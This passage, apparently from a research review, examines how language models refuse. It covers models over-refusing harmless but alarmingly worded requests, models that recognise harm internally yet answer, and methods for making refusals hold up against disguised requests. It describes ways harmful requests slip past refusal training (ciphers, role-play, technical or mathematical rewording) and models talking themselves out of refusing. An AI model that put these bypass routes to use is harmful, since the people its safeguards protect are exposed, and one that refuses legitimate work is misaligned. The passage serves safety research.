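
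Adding a word to a prompt is an imperfect test of how wording affects refusals, because the word can also change how the model interprets the request. In one experiment, adding ten high-scoring words to harmless prompts raised refusals by 37 percentage points, but in 98.6% of those refusals the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted.

In a cleaner test, the researchers took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym without harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little effect on the pattern changed refusals by 2 points at most. Caution about content can't explain this difference if the content stayed the same. A person's choice of words may be weak evidence of their purpose, which would make the sensitivity more reasonable, but refusal would still depend on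 wording.

The result depends on the synonyms being accurate, and only language models checked them. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that safety training causes the sensitivity. Showing this would require changing the training and testing whether the refusals change.

### Stock refusals and reasons

*Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests contained only a stock refusal in one version of the data, only reasons in another, and both in a third. The table shows how two of the models behaved on XSTest's safe questions and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests.

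| Answers used in training | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: safe answered | Mistral 7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Stock refusal and reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |

Removing the stock phrase greatly reduced false refusals. The paper concludes that such phrases make it harder for a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal detection formulas suggest that much of the change was in how readily the models refuse. Without the phrase, the Llama model's d′ (discrimination) rises from about 1.8 to 2.1, while its c (refusal threshold) rises much more, from about −1.2 to −0.5. Mistral's d′ falls on this set of harmful requests and rises slightly on another. The comparison shows that stock phrases make models refuse more, but it is weak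 evidence that they make models discriminate worse.

Two further experiments on the Llama model suggest that a fixed opening makes the model answer fewer safe questions because the wording is always the same. In the first, the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons. This phrase expresses no caution, yet the model answered only 44% of the safe questions, compared with 39% with a stock refusal and 71% without one. In the second, the researchers replaced the single stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones, and the figure rose from 39% to 55%.

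The second experiment distinguishes a learned shortcut from a general increase in caution. The researchers chose five keywords (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained one model for each. All five models learned from the same harmful requests and the same reasons. The only difference was which answers began with a stock refusal. For the "drug" model, these were the 51 or so answers to requests containing the word "drug". Since each model's training data had about the same number of stock refusals, a general increase in caution should have affected all five keywords in much the same way in every model.

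Instead, the false refusals were linked to the keywords. The researchers tested each model on 50 harmless requests per keyword, and for every keyword, the model that answered the fewest was the one trained on stock refusals tied to that word. There are 120 ways to match five models with five keywords, so a perfect match would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The effect is modest, however. Each model answered 6 to 17 percentage points fewer requests with its own keyword than the other four models did on average (about three to eight of the 50 requests). The paper instead compares each model with the reasons-only version, which makes some effects look larger. The "money" model answered 24 points fewer "money" requests than that version, but the other four models also answered 18 points fewer on average, without any stock refusals tied to "money".

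### From false refusals to missed harm

These experiments show that wording alone can cause a refusal, but not that rewording a harmful request will make the same model miss the harm. A model that followed the rule "refuse if harmful or alarmingly worded" would refuse many harmless requests but miss no harmful ones. Under the rule "refuse if harmful and familiarly worded", it would refuse no harmless requests but would miss harmful ones in unfamiliar wording. Under "refuse if alarmingly worded", it would make both kinds of error.

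XSTest can't show whether a model refuses requests because they are harmful or because they contain alarming words. Llama 2 fully or partly refused all 200 unsafe questions, which is what we would expect if it recognized harm. But the unsafe questions contain the same alarming words as the safe ones, so a model that responded only to those words would have refused them too. A test that distinguishes the two explanations would need harmful requests without alarming words.

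Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. In all eight models, replacing a word also lowered refusals of harmful prompts, by 8 to 23 points. The two errors therefore share a cause, at least in small open models. But the harmfulness of the answers, as rated by a separate model, rose by no more than 4 points, so most of the lost refusals did not lead to harmful answers.

Caution and sensitivity to wording can also combine to cause false refusals. A cautious policy brings more harmless requests close to the point of refusal, where a single word can decide the outcome, much as Klerings and colleagues found with grammar. Making a model less cautious reduces false refusals but lets more harmful requests through, whereas making it less dependent on wording could reduce both kinds of error.

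## Recognising harm without refusing it

A model that answers a disguised request it would have refused in plain words may have missed the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. It needs training to recognise the same content in other forms if it missed the harm, but a stronger link between recognition and refusal if it didn't. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the model's output alone can't show which failure occurred.

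A model "recognises" harm here if something in its internal activity or its answer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. This doesn't imply that the model is aware of anything.

A model can also refuse a request without recognising the harm in it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, scores each answer separately for refusal and for any understanding of the specific hazard. The paper calls a refusal without that understanding a blind refusal, which an ordinary safety test would count as a success. A model may also fail to understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judging model had labelled non-harmful. Only 40% were genuine refusals, and in about half, the model had sidestepped the language or failed to produce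 a usable answer.

### Finding a direction and testing it

Since outputs are ambiguous, researchers look inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. To look for a pattern connected with harm, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the lists for each set, and subtract:

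d = (average activity on harmful requests) − (average activity on harmless requests)

They then scale d to length 1 and call it a direction. To score a new request, they multiply each number in its activity by the matching number in d and add the results.

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) for harmful requests and (2, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), with length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 5.4 and the harmless average 0.4. A new request with activity (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, which is closer to the harmful average. The calculation is the same for real models, but with thousands of numbers.

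The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets, including those that have nothing to do with harm. In the data that Llorente-Saguer used to find a direction, all the harmful requests ended with a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did. A detector that checked only the final punctuation would have separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before measuring anything. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which the last token of the instruction explained the scores on a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

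Researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects what the model does. They add a multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it runs and see how its answers change. If the direction reflected only a quirk of the data, such as punctuation, adding it should not change the model's answers about harm. Because any large push can disrupt a model, careful researchers also try pushes of the same size in random directions.

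### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used both methods on open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared a model's activity at the last token of the user's instruction with its activity at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting markers that the chat software adds.

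The useful cases were the model's mistakes, in which it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. When the model answered a harmful request, its internal activity at the end of the instruction resembled its activity for harmful requests it refused. Its activity at the end of the prompt resembled its activity for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activity at the end of the instruction therefore seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and activity at the end of the prompt whether the model would refuse it.

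Zhao and colleagues compared a harmfulness direction, taken from the first point, with a refusal direction. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. But steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things.

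Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which a harmful request calls for a positive answer. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

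The second result is weak evidence on its own, because "No" is the right answer for a cake and also sounds like a refusal. A harmful request is more informative, because the model normally answered "Certainly" and steering along the refusal direction changed this to "No". If that direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the refusal direction may simply trigger words of refusal, which is not quite the same as a decision to decline.

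They also found that some disguised requests kept a high harmfulness score even though the refusal signal was low. In these cases, the model seems to have recognised the harm but not refused the request. However, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that these models process text from left to right, so text placed after a request cannot alter the model's activity at the request's own words. Some of the apparent recognition therefore results from how the models are built.

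### What refusal depends on

A model may hold a good deal of information about a request without that information affecting whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined this in four open models and studied OLMo-3 in the most detail. OLMo-3 is a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer publishes copies from different stages of training.

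Reblitz-Richardson found several moral directions by comparing the model's activity on morally loaded texts, such as fables and everyday dilemmas, with its activity on neutral ones. These directions had settled by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak counterpart in the pretrained model, with a cosine similarity of 0.155. This fits the earlier explanation that models get their understanding from pretraining and their refusals from a much smaller amount of later training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory online post, reports that harm directions from late pretraining can steer the finished model, though only modestly.

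The main experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. A pair might ask for help with embezzling an employer's money and for help with managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's activity from one request to its twin and measured how far this shifted two internal signals, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. The result for each signal is a fraction:

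R(k) = (shift from copying k moral directions) / (shift from copying everything)

| Number of moral directions (k) | R(k) for moral judgement | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the shift in moral judgement, but the shift in refusal stopped growing after the third. Copying the harm direction alone produced 33% of the full shift in refusal, more than copying all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and makes little use of the moral information available to the model. The first claim has weaker support than the second, because the harm direction leaves two thirds of the shift in refusal unexplained.

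The full causal test covers only one model, OLMo-3, and 42 pairs, and the numbers are uncertain. One measure of the gap between refusal and judgement was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so there may be no gap. OLMo-3 is also an unusual model for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17% of the most seriously harmful requests in a separate test. The experiment measured an internal refusal signal, not actual refusals.

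Llama 3.1 behaved differently. In a similar test, copying the moral directions produced 85% of the full shift in refusal and 79% of the shift in judgement, while copying the harm direction alone produced 59% of the shift in refusal. Refusal in that model seems to draw on moral information broadly. The result for Qwen 2.5 was unclear, with only 19 pairs. GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, looked more like OLMo-3, but the evidence is only a correlation.

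If refusal does depend on one narrow signal in some models, a rewording that doesn't activate it could get an answer even when the model has other information that the request is wrong. In a model like Llama 3.1, that other information might still lead to a refusal. Both claims are predictions, because Reblitz-Richardson did not test disguised requests in this way.

### Detectors that learn the wording

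All of this assumes that a harmfulness direction tracks harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give good reasons to doubt this in *False Sense of Security*. They trained detectors to sort harmful requests from harmless ones using the internal activity of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The detectors were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used in training, but between 0% and 43% accurate on harmful requests from two other datasets.

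Guessing would have scored about 50%, so a score near zero means a detector had learned a rule that consistently gave the wrong answer. The grammar of the examples is a likely cause. In the worst cases, the harmful training examples came from a collection of questions and the harmless ones from a collection of instructions, but the new harmful requests were mostly instructions. A detector that had learned to tell questions from instructions would have classified the new requests as harmless.

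A program can be highly accurate on familiar data without understanding meaning. Wang and colleagues showed this with a simple program that counts words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test, usually above 95%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The detectors still labelled 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests without changing their content, the detectors correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Only the phrasing had changed, so it must have caused most of the errors. The detectors also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarmingly worded questions.

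When asked directly whether requests were harmful, three of the models did much better than the detectors, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and that the detectors don't use this understanding. But they report these results only for the original datasets, where the vocabulary often reveals whether a request is harmful. Asking the models about the harmless lookalikes that had fooled the detectors would have been a better test. Even a model that recognises harm when asked about it may not do so while answering the request.

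### Weighing the evidence

The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found is a simple detector, so it could have the same flaw. If the harmful requests that a model answered were worded like those it refused, the model would represent the two groups similarly even if it did not recognise the harm.

Steering is the best evidence that the direction involves more than wording. Zhao and colleagues used it to change a model's answer to a question about harm, whereas Wang and colleagues did not test whether the patterns their detectors use affect the model's behaviour. But steering can show only that a model uses a pattern when it judges harm. If the model's judgement relies partly on alarming words, so will the pattern. The effect also varies between models. In a similar test, Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of a Qwen model's replies. In Llama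 3.1 it appeared to reverse 23%, but none when the test was repeated with pushes of matched size and a random direction for comparison.

Llorente-Saguer's results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues. In 12 small models, a direction fitted to one pair of datasets also separated harmful from harmless requests in other datasets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The direction's AUROC averaged 0.96 to 0.98 on the new harmful requests, even when the harmless ones were XSTest questions that only sound harmful.

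Two differences between the studies may explain the contradiction. Llorente-Saguer found the direction by comparing harmful instructions with harmless instructions, so grammar was less useful as a shortcut. The studies also used different measures, and AUROC, unlike accuracy, does not depend on a cut-off. If a new dataset lowers every score by the same amount, harmful requests will still rank above harmless ones, but many may fall below a detector's cut-off. With a cut-off that allowed 1% false alarms, the direction caught about 80% of harmful requests on average.

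In the same study, two ways of summarising the same layer's activity produced directions 73 degrees apart, and both separated harmful from harmless requests well. So there is no single harmfulness direction, and a direction that detects harmful requests may not be one the model uses.

In a harder comparison, using close lookalikes, the probe that Klerings and colleagues tested was right only about 70% of the time, although its accuracy stayed steady when the grammar changed. But *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately and found that refusals mostly followed harm, though alarming words also caused some refusals of harmless requests.

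There is good evidence that harm and refusal are partly separate inside the models studied, and reasonable evidence that one of the signals is related to harm. It is much less certain that this signal stays accurate on unfamiliar wording. This gap is serious because a disguised request can count as "recognised but not refused" only if the signal works on disguised requests.

### Recognition in formal requests

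When a request is formal, the model may also have to work out what the symbols stand for before it can recognise any harm. The heated sphere described earlier is a harmless example. A model might identify it as an egg while processing the prompt, partway through the solution, or never. It could solve the problem correctly in all three cases, because the physics is the same whether or not the sphere is an egg.

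A model can fail to recognise the harm in a formal request and still give a fully useful answer. It may solve an equation without being able to tell what the equation describes, and the person who wrote the equation will know what the solution means. By contrast, a model that barely understands Hindi is unlikely to give much help with a request in that language.

Researchers who measure a harm signal only at the end of the prompt will miss any recognition that comes later. In their work on *HARC*, a method that trains the harm and refusal signals together, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a harm signal can appear while a model is writing its answer even when it was absent at the prompt. This later signal was weaker for some kinds of request than for others.

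Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of unfamiliar notation in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They changed how harmful and harmless requests were written, but not their content, and gave them to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models could restate 88% to 98% of the altered harmful requests, so they could generally read them. Llama 3.1 refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both in altered text. Qwen 2.5 refused 91% of the altered harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have rated Llama slightly safer, although its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

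Part of the change in Llama came from an introductory text that told the model to expect altered writing. When the researchers put this text around ordinary harmless requests, Llama refused 83% of them. It was reacting largely to the presentation, which in this case made it refuse too much.

The researchers also looked for a harm signal. They used plain requests to find a direction that separated harmful from harmless, then applied it to altered versions of the same requests. It separated these almost perfectly in all four models, but this doesn't establish that the models still recognised the harm, because the direction could have been responding to individual requests. On altered versions of requests that the researchers had held back, it scored between 0.62 and 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. In each model this was lower than its score on plain text.

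Zhang and colleagues withdrew their original result. The lower scores suggest that the harm signal weakened when the writing changed, but with only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, they left open whether the models had lost the information or failed to use it. Their mistake is easy to repeat, because almost any study of reworded requests will include the same request in two forms.

None of these experiments measured a harm signal in requests restated as mathematics. The results for altered text may be weak evidence about equations, because altered text can be turned back into the original almost mechanically, whereas a reader has to infer what the quantities in an equation represent.

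The matched plain and formal requests proposed earlier for measuring refusals could fill this gap. Researchers would use a separate set of requests to find a harm direction, then record its score at the end of each formal prompt and again as the model worked towards an answer. They would also need steering tests to confirm that the direction affects the model's judgement of formal requests as well as plain ones.

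If the score were high at the end of the prompt and the model still answered helpfully, it would have recognised the harm but not refused. If the score rose only during the solution, the model would have recognised the harm too late for a check on the prompt alone to catch it. If the score stayed low throughout, the researchers could ask the model separately to explain what the equation describes. A correct explanation would show that the model could interpret the request but probably had not done so while answering. If the model could not explain the equation at all, training it to refuse more readily would not help it recognise the harm.

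## Training models to judge the request behind the wording

Developers can collect harmful requests in unusual forms and train a model to refuse them. The retraining experiment by Klerings and colleagues suggests that this can work, but the training can also teach the model to refuse harmless requests in the same forms.

Suppose a developer rewrites 250 harmful requests in seven unusual forms each and leaves all the harmless examples in ordinary wording. The model then trains on 1,750 requests in unusual forms, and refusing is correct for all of them. The rule "refuse anything in an unusual form" fits these examples perfectly and is easier to learn than how to judge harm. A model that learned this rule would refuse even harmless requests from a novelist or a mathematician who wrote in those forms.

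Wu and colleagues tried something close to this with Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused 38.7% of the harmful requests in *SORRY-Bench*'s five reworded sets, up from 22.1%. But it also refused 65.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, up from 25.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute this increase to the shortcut. OR-Bench is a poor test of that explanation because its prompts sound alarming but were not written in the seven training forms. A model trained only on refusals may also refuse more of everything. Harmless requests in the seven forms would be a better test.

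### Harmless requests in the same forms

WIFA, the method Wu and colleagues propose, puts harmless requests into the same seven forms as harmful ones. For example, "How can we reduce air pollution?" also appears as a request for dialogue in a thriller. With 500 harmless requests in seven forms each, a model that refused every unusual form would get 3,500 of the 5,250 examples wrong. The model therefore can no longer tell from the form alone how to respond.

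The training answer for each of these examples first restates the request in plain words, then gives the response that the model gave to the plain version before this training. The restatement uses the kind of wording that refusal training already covers. Because a model's earlier words influence its later ones, restating the request plainly can affect whether the model goes on to refuse.

Wu and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on Qwen:

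| Training examples | Reworded harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| Harmless requests in the same forms, no restating | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| Restating, harmless requests in plain wording only | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Both | 63.6% | 69.7% |

Sharing the forms and restating together work best on harmful requests, but sharing the forms without restating made false refusals more common than before, which the shortcut theory doesn't predict. Restating seems to contribute at least as much as sharing the forms.

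The combined version still refuses too much, so the researchers extended it in two ways. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training on the harmful examples and the harmless requests in plain wording. A-GCRT changes what the training penalizes.

### Rewarding the same decision in every form

A-GCRT treats all the versions of one request as a group that should get the same decision. At the point where the model has restated the request and is about to respond, the method compares its preference for openings such as "I'm sorry" with its preference for openings such as "Sure":

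s = (highest score for a refusing opening) − (highest score for an answering opening)

A positive s means that the model leans towards refusing. Each training step takes three versions of a request, calculates s for each, and adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = 0.3 × (consistency + anchor)

The consistency term is the variance of the three scores, so it is zero when they are equal. The anchor term depends on their average, a. It is 5 − a for a harmful request and 5 + a for a harmless one, with negative results counted as zero. It therefore pushes the average to 5 or above for harmful requests and to −5 or below for harmless ones.

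For a harmful request, the penalty works out as follows:

| Scores in three forms | Consistency | Anchor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| −4, −4, −4 | 0 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Consistency alone isn't enough, as the third row shows, because a model that answers a harmful request in every form is perfectly consistent. The anchor alone allows inconsistency. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 satisfy it because they average 5, even though the model is undecided about one of the forms. In the experiments, the model refused 74.5% of harmless prompts with the consistency term alone, 48.7% with the anchor alone, and 17.4% with both.

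### Results on Qwen and Llama

The table adds d′, the measure of how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The two kinds of request come from different benchmarks, so changes in d′ within a model are more informative than the value of d′ itself.

| Model | Reworded harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 22.1% | 25.7% | −0.1 |
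| Qwen, WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% | 0.2 |
| Qwen, A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 30.5% | 30.9% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WIFA-Boost | 46.8% | 64.3% | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, A-GCRT | 42.2% | 38.9% | 0.1 |

WIFA-Boost has the best headline figure, but it mostly makes models more likely to refuse. On Llama, its refusals distinguished harmful from harmless requests less well than the original model's did. Only A-GCRT on Qwen clearly improved this distinction, and that result may depend on a lucky choice of setting. When the researchers changed only the target, from 5 to 2.5, 7.5 or 10, Qwen refused 29%, 49% and 61% of the harmless prompts, respectively, all more than the original model did.

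The size of A-GCRT's gain also depends on which model judges the answers. About 17 of its 24.6 points on Qwen come from one of the five reworded sets, which uses a simple letter cipher. The main judge, another Qwen model, classified 10% of the original model's answers on that set as refusals, whereas GPT-4o classified 98% as refusals. Many of the answers were probably neither refusals nor useful to the asker, and the judges seem to have classified them differently. With GPT-4o as judge, the overall gain shrinks to 11.2 points and the rise in d′ is about half as large. On the other four sets, however, the average gain is larger with GPT-4o as judge than with the main judge (13 points against 9), so some of the improvement is real.

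The set closest to abstract reformulation contains requests reworded in technical terms. On this set, WIFA-Boost raised refusals by 6 to 19 points across Qwen, Llama and Mistral. A-GCRT raised them by about 9 points on Llama and Mistral and had no effect on Qwen.

Wu and colleagues also tested 15 families of disguised request that they had left out of training. Averaged over the three models, the share of these requests that got harmful answers fell from 47% to 10% with WIFA-Boost and to 12% with A-GCRT. This is strong evidence that the training carries over to forms the models hadn't seen, but several of the 15 rely on role-play, as two of the training forms do, and none is mathematical. For the one family that uses a cipher, harmful answers became more common in three of the six trained models, though the rate stayed below 20%. Practice at restating requests may have helped those models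 read text they couldn't read before.

### Reasoning before answering

Restating a request involves a little reasoning, and a model can do much more before it responds. Wu and colleagues compared WIFA with an existing method that trains models to write out safety reasoning before answering. On Llama, that method did better than WIFA-Boost on both measures, refusing 54.5% of the reworded harmful requests and 52.7% of the harmless prompts. On Qwen, it refused 88% of the harmless prompts.

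Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, gives a model a written policy to reason about. In the company's published example, o1 decoded a request written in a simple letter cipher, identified what the user wanted, compared that with the policy in its reasoning and concluded that it should refuse. A model that works this way can refuse harmful requests in cipher without having seen any during safety training, provided it can decode them and applies the policy to the result.

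One chosen example can't show how reliably this happens. OpenAI also claimed strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but its announcement gives no figures. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the attacks in OpenAI's tests were designed for use against models that don't reason in this way. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found o1 still relatively vulnerable in a small early test of 20 mathematically encoded requests, even with an added safety reminder.

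#### What repeated sampling reveals

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with ordinary refusal training can't handle harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, or can but do so unreliably. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with direct refusals and 30,000 helpful examples, then tested it on four forms of request that weren't in the training data. The model's single most likely answer was harmful 61% of the time on average. When the researchers instead drew 64 varied answers to each request and counted a failure only if all 64 were harmful, the failure rate fell to 18%.

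They conclude that the model knows enough about safety but that refusal training doesn't consistently bring that knowledge out. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that ten tries inflated the failure rates in the grammar study. A model that refused 5% of the time at random would refuse at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time, so a large fall doesn't show that the refusals have anything to do with harm. Sampling as many answers to harmless requests in the same forms would show whether the refusals depend on harm or occur by chance.

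The training method built on this idea has better support. The researchers gave GPT-4o guidelines for writing out its reasoning about each harmful request. It had to work in steps, review them, rate their safety from 0 to 1 and base its final response on the rating. They kept only the examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then deleted the guidelines from the prompts before training, much as OpenAI deleted its policy text. On the same four forms, harmful answers fell from 61% to 16% in the smaller model and from 69% to 15% in one with 70 billion parameters.

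Training a model to reason in steps can fail without the review and rating. On one form of request, a model trained only to reason in steps gave harmful answers 30% of the time, compared with 31.5% for ordinary refusal training. Adding the review and rating reduced this to 11%, and also requiring the response to follow the rating reduced it to 4.5%. In one published example, a model trained without that last requirement recognized the problem, rating its own reasoning 0.0 for safety, but still gave the harmful answer. On another form of request, reasoning in steps alone cut harmful answers from 50% to 2.5%.

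A fifth, more adaptive kind of disguise still succeeded 68% of the time against the smaller reasoning model and 58% against the larger one. The rates dropped to 14% and 4% when the researchers put a guideline suited to that disguise before each request. The same guideline did little for models with ordinary refusal training, so the reasoning models had evidently learned to use such advice. Adding a guideline is a quick fix, but someone has to notice the disguise first, so these results don't show how well the models would resist unknown disguises.

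These tests didn't include harmful requests in mathematical form either. The helpfulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, so they can't show whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming.

#### When reasoning works against refusal

Learning to reason doesn't always make a model safer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after harmless training in mathematics or coding, models can reason their way out of refusing harmful requests, for example by assuming without evidence that the user has a good purpose. A model that has learned to treat every equation as an exercise might make the same assumption about a harmful request written in formal notation.

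Some unsafe behaviour survives *deliberative alignment*, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model. Visible safety reasoning can also leak harmful information and reveal how the model decides, according to Wang, Tang and colleagues in *More Thinking, Less Talking*. Wang, Qin and colleagues hide their model's safety reasoning from users.

Some recent commercial models do well on reworded requests, as Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. These models go through several kinds of training, so their results can't show how much of the success comes from reasoning.

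### Strengthening the signals inside the model

Reasoning tries to make a model act on what it recognises by having it write the recognition down. HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues published in 2026, works on the internal signals directly. Its training measures how closely the model's activity lines up with the harmfulness direction (p₁) and with the refusal direction (p₂), using cosine similarity. The penalties are

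harmful request: max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)

harmless request: max(0, p₁) + max(0, p₂)

where m is a target level. If m were 0.5, a harmful request with p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = −0.1 would have a penalty of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, mostly for the missing refusal signal. HARC applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that harm the model recognises late can still lead to a refusal. A further term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

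The formula only adds two separate objectives, although the researchers describe this as coupling the two signals. It does not make refusal depend on harm, so any link between the two signals has to come from both rising on the same requests during training.

The training cut the average rate of harmful answers across four kinds of disguised request from 43% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen 2.5 7B. False refusals on XSTest also fell, from 11% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9% to 3% on Qwen, and general ability hardly changed. Plain fine-tuning on the same data reduced harmful answers by a smaller amount, and it more than doubled false refusals.

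The averages don't show that training helped much less with one of the four kinds of disguise. On the other three, harmful answers fell from 46% to 3% in Llama and from 70% to 6% in Qwen. On the fourth, they fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Requests of this kind barely registered on either signal, and after training the models still represented them much like harmless ones. The improvement was larger in Llama 3.1 70B, from 69% to 24%.

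Chua and colleagues attribute the exception to a training signal that shrinks when a request's activity is nearly at right angles to both directions. But for activity of a given size, cosine similarity responds to small changes in proportion to the sine of the angle, so it responds most at right angles. A likelier explanation is that the training data contained harmful requests in ordinary wording, and what the model learned from them carried over only to disguised requests that it already represented in a similar way.

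To fix this, they suggest including such requests when finding the directions. Like the added guideline, this adds the difficult form to the method's data but leaves it unclear whether the method will handle the next difficult form. Another option is to combine HARC with preference training, but the effect was inconsistent. It cut the average rate of harmful answers from 9% to 1.5% on Llama but doubled it from 13% to 26% on Qwen.

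### Screening the answer

A developer can also rely less on the request and check the model's response. The late harm signal that Chua and colleagues found gives some support for this. A version of HARC that trained only on the answer reduced harmful answers about as much as the full method, although it caused more false refusals.

Screening a model's answers works best when a disguised request gets a plainly worded answer, because a safety classifier can then judge familiar text, however strange the request was. The classifier has to work quickly, though, since if it runs while the user is reading, it can only cut off the rest of the answer.

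A formal request may get a formal answer. The answer to the sphere problem is a little over five minutes, and nobody could tell from that number alone that the problem was about an egg. If the classifier also reads the request, it has the same information as the model, but it too must work out what the symbols describe. Like any filter, it can't identify a purpose that appears in neither the request nor the answer.

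### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training a model. If the model never learned the material, no rewording can make the model reveal it. In principle, this protects against unfamiliar forms of a request as well as familiar ones, because the model doesn't have to recognise that the request is harmful.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model protects less when the model can work out what is missing. Hacking, for example, draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model much less useful. Facts that are hard to deduce from other knowledge may be easier to keep out.

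Removal is particularly weak against mathematical requests, which can already contain the specialist knowledge needed to answer them. Even if a developer deleted every recipe from the training data, the model would still solve the sphere problem, because whoever wrote the equation has already applied that knowledge. The problem states the sizes and temperatures, and solving it takes only physics.

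### Which gains reach unfamiliar forms

The approaches fail under different conditions, which matters more for a new form than their average scores do.

| Approach | What has to go right with a new form | Results outside the training forms |
|---|---|---|
| WIFA | The model restates the request correctly and judges the restatement | Large average gains on 15 families; smaller or no gains on technical wording |
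| Reasoning with guidelines | The reasoning notices the harm and the response follows it | Large gains on four forms, smaller on a fifth until researchers added advice about it |
| HARC | The request or answer produces some harm signal | Large gains on three forms, small on a fourth in the smaller models |
| Answer screening | The harm shows in the answer | Some indirect support from HARC's measurements |
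| Removing knowledge | The answer needs knowledge that the model lacks and can't deduce | Not tested in these studies |

Training methods can extend refusals to forms that were not in the training data, but the gains are uneven, and the reported forms are mostly ordinary language in a new setting. The only direct test with mathematics used 20 requests on an early version of o1, a model now two years old. That test is too small and too old to show how current models behave.

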